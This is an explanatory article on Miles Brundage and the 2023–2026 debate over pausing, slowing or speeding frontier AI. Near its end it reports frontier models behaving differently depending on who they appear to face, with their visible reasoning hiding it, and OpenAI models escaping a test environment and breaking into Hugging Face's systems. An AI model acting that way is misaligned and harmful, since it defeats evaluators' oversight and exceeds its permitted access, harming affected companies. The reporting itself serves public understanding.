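# Miles Brundage on whether AI progress should speed up, slow down, or stay the same

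## Brundage and the debate over pausing AI, 2023 to 2024

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2024. In late 2024, shortly after leaving, he published an essay on his Substack titled "Should AI Progress Speed Up, Slow Down, or Stay the Same?" The question had become a public dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months.

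A pause would halt the training of AI systems above some level of capability, for a fixed or open-ended period. A slowdown would deliberately make AI capabilities advance more slowly, without halting progress. Both proposals usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, so work on smaller systems would continue.

### Brundage at OpenAI

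Brundage earned his doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University. He then did postdoctoral work at Oxford, and he also worked for a time at the US Department of Energy. At OpenAI he started as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and finished as senior advisor for AGI readiness. In that last role, he advised OpenAI's executives and board on how prepared they were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. His teams started the company's external red teaming program, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behavior. They also led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests used to assess them.

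Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and gave his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted time for research that he thought would do more good outside industry, and he found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight, although he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write them. He also wanted to be less biased, and to have others see him that way. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

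His judgment that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either, drew the most attention. Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated his exit and the breakup of his AGI Readiness team as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Fortune (2024) noted that the company had already dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, that May. Brundage's own statement was milder. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree with his judgment, said it was a separate question whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time, and still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

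Brundage planned to study, among other problems, the ideal pace of AI progress. He wanted a discussion "beyond 'e/acc vs. Pause AI'", the dispute between effective accelerationists, who favored building AI as fast as possible, and campaigners who wanted a halt. He wondered whether economists could summarize AI's costs and benefits in a single figure, a "social cost of silicon", as they had tried to do for carbon emissions.

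### The 2023 letter and its aftermath

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. By May 5 the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

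"More powerful than GPT-4" was a loose threshold. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested using a training run's total computation as a stand-in for capability. It also conceded that the regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help build the political will for them.

The labs did not pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that also raised safety issues, and he criticized the letter for lacking "technical nuance". In May, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported, he signed a one-sentence statement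 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit anyone to stopping work.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected the letter to bring an immediate pause and had wanted to make it respectable to ask for one. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the investor Reid Hoffman accused the signatories of "virtue signaling" that damaged their credibility with AI developers. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote for the institute that the companies had if anything sped up. He could point to several government actions: an executive order from President Biden, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because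 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the new chatbots were alarming legislators independently of the letter.

### Time to prepare

The fullest early case for slowing down came out three months before the letter. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, complained that people who feared extinction from AI would attempt almost impossible technical feats to prevent it, yet dismissed slowing AI as too hard. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that a delay of even a year or two would be very valuable, because safety research and policy work would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion could change quickly, as it had in February 2020. She also argued that such restraint was not unusual, since biologists had halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and many countries had shunned human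 cloning without an explicit agreement. She concluded tentatively that some effort to slow AI was probably a good idea, and that the idea certainly deserved thought.

Brundage, then at OpenAI, replied to Grace in a comment under peterhartree's thread *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). He agreed with many of her points but thought she had grouped together too many different things, from cutting investment in computing power to agreeing on best practices. He took slowing AI to mean, roughly, slowing the growth in capability of the world's best or typical AI systems, deployed or not. He also thought labs could behave much more safely without slowing down, because safety work mainly lacked good ideas and people to carry them out, though he acknowledged that this could change.

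The main reply to the argument from time was that safety researchers would waste the extra time. Alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, depends on trying methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would confine this work to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment, since safety researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, and in her judgment most of the theory they produced was useless or misleading. Her critics answered that a model can learn to please the people training it while keeping different goals, so good behavior in GPT-4 proved little, and the dispute remained unresolved.

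Her essay was part of an online debate in September 2023, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). Nobody defended the letter's plain six-month pause. Most participants thought labs needed longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway, which fits what Altman had said about GPT-5. One alternative was to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have advanced models to study, and then pause for slightly less time than the lead over the nearest rival. Alexander pointed out that this requires knowing when danger is near and how big the lead is. David Manheim proposed tying the length of the pause to the creation of a regulator for frontier models.

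### Rivals and careful developers

If the United States pauses and China does not, China catches up. A poorly enforced pause would also give an advantage to companies that care less about safety, because those that care most are the most likely to comply. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, and illegal labs to rent computing power there.

The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That answer works for the six-month pause the letter proposed, but not for the longer pause that new institutions would need. Tegmark argued more broadly that the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had, and that it had its own reasons to fear a system no one could control.

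Grace questioned whether the situation was a race at all, and used a simple game to show why. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With no further danger, building is always the better choice, which is the usual picture of an arms race. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. The average results for player 1 and player 2 are:

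| | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds off** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now the best move is to copy the other player. If the rival builds, a player loses 6 by building and 10 by holding off; if the rival holds off, the player loses 1 by building and nothing by holding off. The kind of game depends on the chance of disaster. With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the rival does when that chance is below 45%, and should never build when it is above 90%. In between, the best move depends on what each player expects the other to do. Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers. Her point was that people were using "we are in a race" as a premise when it is a conclusion.

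Belrose's essay raises a strong objection to this way out. Governments act on the danger they believe in, and she doubted that all of them would accept the pessimists' estimate when AGI promised such large economic and military gains. Any government that signed an agreement would be tempted to continue in secret. An agreement therefore depends heavily on verification, the technical or institutional means of checking that a company or country complies. A few people were willing to pause without it. In *We're not ready*, a 2023 forum essay, Holden Karnofsky judged that an American moratorium on training runs beyond the current state of the art would probably be good even before any progress on international enforcement.

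### Overhang

Overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Chips keep improving while training is paused, so when the pause ends, companies can immediately train much larger models. Researchers and the public would then have less chance to find and fix mistakes than if progress had been gradual.

Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum buys in graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years, which implies a 16-fold gain over ten years and a 256-fold gain over twenty. At that rate, six months yields a gain of about 15%. The argument is a serious objection to long pauses, but it was a weak one to the six-month pause the letter requested, unless companies also stockpiled chips during it. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, added that governments might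 never dare to lift a long pause, because everyone could see the jump that would follow.

Grace's colleague Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found no examples, as he reported in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of the post, land speed records were accepted as a partial example. His finding counts against treating a jump as certain, but it does not settle much about AI, where demand from video games and data centers could keep chips improving through a ban on training. Belrose accepted that lifting a pause in stages would soften the jump, but she did not trust politicians to follow a careful schedule.

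### The case for going faster

Overhang was also an argument for speed. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because less spare computing power would have accumulated by then. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum essay, spelled out another premise this conclusion needs, that time during the final stretch is worth more than the time given up beforehand. Altman favored speed early on, but he expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments later.

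Others wanted AI to advance quickly because of its potential benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Alexander worried about what would happen if the world never developed advanced AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without advanced AI at more than 50%. He still thought short, well-chosen pauses could be worthwhile, because they would reduce the first risk without adding much to the second. Grace and Aguirre both replied that narrower systems could bring many of the medical benefits, a claim that was plausible but unproven in 2024.

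Brundage took the benefits of AI as seriously as the accelerationists did. He thought it could, within years, produce enough growth for people to retire early and live well, provided governments distributed the gains. But he saw that existing benefits were not reaching people who lacked money or knew little about AI, and training a stronger model does not by itself change that.

The remaining argument for speed was competition between countries. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" that the United States had to stay well ahead of China. In his departure statement, Brundage called proposals to race a competing country as fast as possible especially bad. He wrote that a zero-sum attitude made it more likely that developers would cut corners on safety and that someone would attack Taiwan, where much of the chip supply chain is located.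 He thought Western countries would very probably stay ahead, but that cooperation was still essential because autocratic countries had the hardware and methods to build very sophisticated systems anyway. He knew that many people found this view naive, but thought they had overlooked how often international cooperation had kept catastrophic risks in check.

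## The 2024 post: faster, slower or the same

Since at least 2015, Brundage had been asking how fast AI should advance. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), he proposed that researchers build quantitative models of the field's progress. He also asked whether progress in some areas should be "accelerated, decelerated, or modulated in some other way", and what responsibility companies, policymakers and consumers had for the rate of progress. The text of his late-2024 essay was unavailable, so the rest of this section discusses the question in its title, not his answer.

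The policy advice he gave in November 2024 did not depend on choosing a speed. He and Grace Werner published the first of three sets of suggestions for the incoming Trump administration, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized in *AI #91*. They accepted the goal of American competitiveness but argued that it required strong safety efforts, because market pressure tempts companies to cut corners. They also argued that delaying safety standards would leave companies unsure what rules they would face later. Their suggestions included prizes and an emphasis on "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people. Mowshowitz thought the advice was better than the likely default but probably not enough.

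### Faster than what?

In 2022, Brundage defined slowing AI in terms of how fast the systems' capabilities grow. Mowshowitz distinguished that growth from people learning to get more out of existing models. He expected this learning to continue, and to raise productivity a great deal, even if capabilities stopped growing. A government could therefore slow frontier training and still see AI spread quickly through the economy.

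The public's impression of the latest chatbot is a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing, so anyone who wants to control that speed needs a better measure. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI predicted in *AI #91* that models would next improve on specialized technical tasks that most people never see, creating "an illusion that progress is standing still".

"Stay the same" is the most ambiguous of the three options, because steady progress could mean a constant growth rate or a constant yearly gain. Suppose capability could be scored on a single scale and rose from 1 to 2 in the first year. After ten years, it would reach 1,024 if it kept doubling, but only 11 if it kept gaining one point a year. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, keeping the growth rate the same would require deliberately slowing progress.

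People were still confused about the baseline in 2026. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, signed that year's call for tools to control the pace of frontier development. He explained in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Keeping AI progress at or below today's rate would take far more restraint.

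### If nobody knows the right speed

Some people in late 2024 were confident about the answer. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Ball complained that the commission had made this its top recommendation, in a report of nearly 800 pages, without weighing any tradeoffs.

Some policies are better than others even when the right speed is uncertain. A society may have reason to give something up to keep the ability to decide later, when it knows more. The value of that ability is called option value. The following numbers are hypothetical and do not come from Brundage.

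Suppose there is a 90% chance that advanced AI carries low risk and a 10% chance that it carries high risk. If the risk is low, going fast is worth 100 and going slowly is worth 80, because the benefits arrive later. If the risk is high, going fast is worth −100 and going slowly is worth 60. With only two choices, always going fast is slightly better, averaging 80 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100) compared with 78 for always going slowly (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60).

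Suppose developers go fast by default but can slow down when a warning appears, and that it appears in 70% of the high-risk cases. If there are no false alarms, the average rises to 91.2, so the ability to slow down is worth up to 11.2. But if false alarms also slow development in half of the low-risk cases, the average falls to 82.2 and the ability is worth only up to 2.2.

The general formula is 16*d* − 18*f*, where *d* is the share of high-risk cases the warning catches and *f* is the share of low-risk cases where it goes off by mistake. Slowing down gains 160 points when the risk is high and loses 20 when it is low, but low-risk cases are nine times as common. With *d* at 70%, developers would do better to ignore the warning if it gave false alarms in more than about 62% of low-risk cases.

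People also disagree about the chance of high risk. The table keeps the same payoffs and the same 70% detection rate, and changes only that chance:

| Chance of high risk | Always fast | Always slow | Slow on warning, no false alarms | Slow on warning, false alarms in half of low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 90 | 79 | 95.6 | 86.1 |
| **10%** | 80 | 78 | 91.2 | 82.2 |
| **20%** | 60 | 76 | 82.4 | 74.4 |

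The better default switches from fast to slow when the chance is about 11%, so someone who puts it at 5% should go fast and someone who puts it at 20% should go slowly. Both would do better with a reliable warning and the ability to act on it, so accelerationists and supporters of a slowdown could agree to build them. With the unreliable warning, each would do better to stick with their default.

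### Waiting for a warning

A warning is useful only if someone can see it and respond in time. Ball and Mowshowitz agreed in November 2024 that policy should begin with transparency and building the government's capacity to act later. Ball wanted any replacement for President Biden's executive order on AI to keep its reporting requirements for frontier labs, biological models and large data centers. In terms of the example, those reports would help the government catch more high-risk cases and mistake fewer low-risk cases for high-risk ones.

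They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Ball thought the government did not yet know enough about catastrophic risk to impose controls on the models themselves, and that it would choose better if it waited. Mowshowitz thought this very unlikely. Ball himself expected machines smarter than people within several years, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that action would be needed within 18 months. Laws and agencies take time to set up, so a government that waits for a warning before building them may be unable to act on it.

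A late response is worth less even if it works. If some of the damage is done by the time developers slow down in a high-risk case, slowing might be worth 0 instead of 60. In the original example, with a 10% chance of high risk, the value of a warning without false alarms would then drop from 11.2 to 7. With false alarms in half of the low-risk cases, slowing down after each warning would yield 78, which is less than always going fast would yield.

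Slowing down too early also has drawbacks. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a critical window in which extra time would do the most good. Nobody can know exactly when that window will open. A pause that comes too soon uses up time when safety work is less effective, and it also stops the progress that would show when the window is. The essay therefore favors slowing progress by an adjustable amount over halting it completely. Belrose had made a similar point about safety research.

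The progress that provides the information also brings the danger closer. In the same essay, Brundage proposes tripwires, which are conditions agreed beforehand that would trigger a slowdown. He also matches each way of slowing down to the part of the AI industry where the risk comes from. He was not sure that a slowdown would ever be desirable. Agreeing on tripwires early would at least prevent companies from arguing about what a warning means after they have a product to sell, though a badly chosen tripwire could produce many false alarms.

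### What a delay costs

In the example, an unnecessary slowdown loses 20 points, and much of the disagreement about speed is over whether that penalty is too small. The most direct harm from delay is the one Andreessen had stressed, deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. If we count only those people, and count each life equally, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points.

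Waiting for advanced AI would also do less harm if medical research without it were about to reduce deaths from aging sharply, because more of the people alive today would live to benefit from AI later.

Including future generations makes delay look much better, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a year's delay would hardly affect them. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to giving future generations so much weight. People deciding on housing rules, medical treatment or war seldom accept large costs in the coming decades for very distant effects, because nobody can predict those effects. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the far future, but not to dismiss the case for caution. An AI catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are alive now, and the calculation above counts only them.

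Faster progress may also improve humanity's chances of survival. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, quotes a paper arguing that concern for long-term survival should usually favor faster technological development. Some technologies reduce dangers directly, as vaccines do for plagues, and greater wealth makes societies more willing to pay for safety. If AI reduced other dangers in these ways, slowing it when its own risk was low would leave people exposed to them for longer. If this lowers the value of going slowly in a low-risk case from 80 to 60, the ability to slow down is still worth 11.2 when there are no false alarms. But if false alarms occur in half of the low-risk cases, using it is worse than always going fast.

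The paper's claim is about technology in general over the long run, and the paper accepts that particular technologies can raise the risk. It gives little guidance on a one-year delay to a single technology that might be unusually dangerous. It also recommends managing risks and adopting good safety measures along the way, which is close to what Brundage and Werner asked for.

### Restraint in principle and in practice

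*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* separates what an ideal civilization would do from what the existing one can manage. It calls the case for restraint in an ideal civilization "quite strong", especially the case for "building the brakes", which means creating the option to hold back AI capabilities if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. A wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably use a good deal of restraint as it approached transformative AI, even though delay has downsides for people alive today and for humanity's wider security. The hard questions are whether particular forms of restraint are feasible, and whether they would be desirable when carried out by real governments and companies.

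The worked example describes the ideal case, in which AI development slows down when developers decide it should. If one country slows down alone while its rivals continue, slowing down in a high-risk case might be worth −80, only slightly better than the −100 from going fast. Even with no false alarms, the ability to slow down would then be worth 1.4, compared with 11.2 when everyone slows down together. Most of the value in the example therefore comes from coordination, which Belrose doubted governments could achieve.

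An institution strong enough to slow frontier AI development could also do harm by keeping development slow after the danger had passed, as Barnett feared, or by protecting favored companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement Ball signed, calls for tools to control the pace of automated AI research without saying when anyone should use them, and one signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A person can support building these tools without knowing the right speed, but still has to judge whether the people who control them would use them well.

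## What Brundage argued next, December 2024 to 2026

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through problems step by step and did unusually well at mathematics and programming. Brundage published *Time's Up for AI Policy* the same day, writing that developers were "almost certain" to build AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain within the next few years. He wanted governments and companies to prepare faster, which is consistent with his 2022 view that labs could behave much more safely without slowing down. He did not say whether AI was progressing too fast.

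### Running out of time

Brundage expected rapid progress to continue because developers already knew how to achieve it. They had larger versions of existing models on the way and had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He also expected bigger data centers, agents that operate computers, and AI systems that do more of the work of AI research. He thought only a war over AI or a government crackdown after a catastrophe would leave developers short of ideas, chips or energy. He admitted that he had no airtight argument and asked readers to trust him that company leaders were not exaggerating. His six years at OpenAI made him well placed to judge this, but outsiders could not check it.

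His top priority for policymakers was security. If a government cannot stop people from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot govern the technology. Theft would also undermine a slowdown, since a rival could take the leading model and continue from there. By the end of 2025, he wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States, many more government AI experts with security clearances, better safety practices at companies, and progress in international talks on military AI. In January 2026, the country still had no federal regulation of AI, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

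The essay's urgency reflects a change in Brundage's view of forecasting. He had once told effective altruists that predicting when AI would reach certain abilities was not necessarily the best use of their time, arguing that many good policies would be the same whatever the date. He later concluded that most policymakers will not act unless they think a problem is urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. His example was COVID, which arrived after many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

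He could still believe that the best policies depend little on dates, because he had only changed his mind about how to get governments to adopt them. But a government that expects superhuman AI within a few years may decide to race, as the congressional commission had recommended a month earlier, so urgency doesn't necessarily lead to caution.

### A project that could afford to slow down

Earlier in December, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage had proposed a "CERN for AI" to reduce the pressure to race. The name refers to the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centers. Its members would then work together on safety research and agree on a plan for building AI well beyond human level. They would pool their resources to build it only then, and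 finally share its benefits around the world.

Under the proposal, Brundage expected AI capabilities to advance faster overall once the members combined their chips, engineers and trade secrets, and he thought they probably should if the safety and security work was going well. Experts, governments and the public would first discuss how much risk to accept, such as whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. If the project could not meet the agreed limit in time, it could slow down and use its computers for safer work. A slowdown would therefore depend on evidence about safety, much as it would under the tripwires he had proposed.

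The leading companies were so close in capability that any of them could lose its position by stopping to fix a safety problem. A project far ahead of everyone else would have what Brundage called "breathing room". A small outside group would also have less reason to cut corners, because it could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely.

He acknowledged that the project could slow down only so much before outsiders caught up. If a project is *L* months ahead and moves at a fraction *s* of its rivals' speed, they catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months (this calculation is not Brundage's). With a 12-month lead, it could stop completely for 12 months or work at half speed for 24. Theft could wipe out the lead at once, which is one reason he put security first.

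Brundage suggested that companies start by joining in small steps. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, another might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. He also suggested assurance contracts, which bind nobody until enough parties have signed. Such a contract could also help with a slowdown. If the chance of disaster is in the middle range of Grace's game, each player's best move is to copy the other, and the contract removes the fear of holding off alone. If the chance is lower, each player would gain by cheating after signing, so the contract would also need inspections and penalties.

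Brundage raised the most serious historical objection to his own plan. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control, failed, and he accepted that his plan might fail too. He replied that AI had begun in private companies instead of a military project, and that its supply chain was easier to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential for producing advanced chips, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. This is a good reason to think governments could monitor an AI agreement, but a weaker reason to think they would sign one, since he also conceded that the United States and China had little or no trust in each other.

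The project could also give a few people too much power. Brundage wanted governments, the public and, for some decisions, people chosen at random to share control of the project. He cited CERN and regulated electric utilities as examples of shared control over centralized facilities, but neither controls anything as powerful as the AI he had in mind.

### No American monopoly

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek had trained it with far fewer chips than its American rivals had. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage argued that superhuman AI requires only computing power, data, and dozens to hundreds of talented scientists and engineers. He argued that China had the talent and was acquiring the rest. At OpenAI he had seen other companies match each advance within a few years at most and usually within months,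 often at much lower cost. He therefore thought the United States could keep a lead but not a monopoly.

This did not change the speed he wanted, but it reduced the extra time an American slowdown could provide. With a six-month lead, a project could work at half speed for only a year, or less if its rivals sped up by copying it. The argument is also a problem for the CERN for AI, which depends on a large lead. Brundage had suggested dividing the project's technical secrets among its teams so that no single leak would reveal everything, but he worried that too much secrecy would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

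He supported tighter American controls on chip exports, which are meant to slow China down, while arguing that the two countries also had to cooperate. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) concluded that export controls had slowed China's efforts to catch up but would only delay very powerful Chinese AI. They rejected Amodei's goal of a world where only the United States has the most advanced systems. They warned that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, China might build enormous data centers faster than the United States could. This added to the dangers Brundage had already raised of corner-cutting and war over Taiwan.

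Brundage and Werner wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it did not intend to destabilize the Chinese government, and to negotiate protections against catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They did not propose a joint slowdown. But they thought each side would need to verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking computing power, and a slowdown agreement would need the same kind of monitoring. After a later summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, argued that such cooperation could work if its goals were modest, and a joint slowdown would be far more ambitious.

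### What inspectors could check

The forum essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* favors a different model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Brundage also liked this idea, but in June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, he explained its limits in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. An AI inspectorate would need access to the largest data centers and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA largely had both, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, yet war broke out anyway. Inspectors can establish that someone is breaking an agreement, but governments still have to decide how to respond.

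Brundage thought the computing supply chain would be easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centers and the ten most capable models, but tracking the top 100 would be much harder. It might also be very hard to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated AI research. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would therefore be easier to check than one to limit how fast AI systems improve other AI systems.

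Time is another problem. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from being able to build a bomb, which gave diplomats time to respond to a violation. Brundage thought the equivalent period for some dangerous changes in AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he allowed that the most dangerous activities might take months. He hoped AI auditors could help human inspectors keep up. Countries that distrusted one another would then have to agree on which AI auditors to trust.

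*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which Brundage coauthored, likewise tied the political feasibility of agreements to verification. Brundage applied similar reasoning to companies in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He wrote that frontier developers need standards that define what is safe and secure enough, incentives to meet them, and evidence that they are doing so. He preferred a federal law with fines, backed by private incentives such as lower insurance premiums. The evidence could come from published information, outside assessments and protected whistleblowers.

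Brundage thought suspicion among competitors was already leading companies to cut corners, so better evidence could reduce the pressure to race even if no one agreed on a speed limit. To agree on a slowdown, companies would also need a standard for how fast is too fast, which he did not propose. His triad covers safety and security.

### Auditing the companies

Brundage spent the following year mainly on the problem of evidence. In 2025 he cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI companies, and he launched it publicly in January 2026. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough to pay for 14 staff for two years. AVERI develops standards and runs pilot projects but does not intend to become a major auditing firm. Brundage expected that insurers, investors and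 large customers could push AI companies to hire auditors even if governments did not require audits.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that people could agree on the need for audits while disagreeing strongly about the pace of AI progress. He had not reversed his own position on speed. He also connected auditing to the AI race, because companies have less reason to cut corners when they trust their competitors to follow the same rules.

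Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best outside assessments that companies already receive. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and has them examine the whole company. At Level 4, which Kahn described as "treaty grade" assurance, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and his colleagues recommended Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and judged that Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. An international slowdown that depended on such assurance would therefore have to wait for better methods.

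Audits could still help check a more limited promise. Under the paper's proposal, auditors could examine training processes and how a company allocates its computing power, which could show whether it was moving more chips into automated AI research. The paper also called for continuous monitoring, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. But the proposal focuses on models whose weights companies keep private, and only part of it applies to models that anyone can download, such as R1.

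By September 2026, Amodei was proposing that outside evaluators confirm whether a slowdown was real. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported objections to Amodei's plan that are also relevant to Brundage's. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warned that auditors who work alongside a company's staff befriend them and find it harder to criticize them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expected politics and commercial interests to influence what a company removed from published findings.

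The auditing paper had already addressed some of these concerns. It recommended staff interviews, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. Companies could publish redacted reports, but their boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full versions. Sharing the full versions helps only if those boards and regulators are willing to act on bad news.

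Testing the models themselves may be harder. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models behaved somewhat differently depending on whom they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said researchers did not really know how to solve this problem.

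Even an accurate audit does not force a company to change course. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argued that outside testing alone would not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage's triad allows for this by pairing evidence with incentives, but he was wary of one of the strongest incentives, requiring government approval before companies release AI systems. In the launch post, he said this would "rarely if ever be the right approach".

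*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* takes the opposite view. It calls for independent audits backed by the power to block a release, and argues that this would build the institutions needed for a pause if the evidence ever justified one. Blocking a release would not by itself slow research inside a company, because developers can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Auditors with the access Brundage wants might detect that work, but stopping it would still require a government or an enforceable agreement.

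## Slowing AI becomes a policy question, July to December 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, made "pacing" the usual word for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, especially of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less serious incidents.

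### The July letter

The letter later reached 1,386 signatures. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quoted a count from the first evening showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Many of the most senior researchers signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

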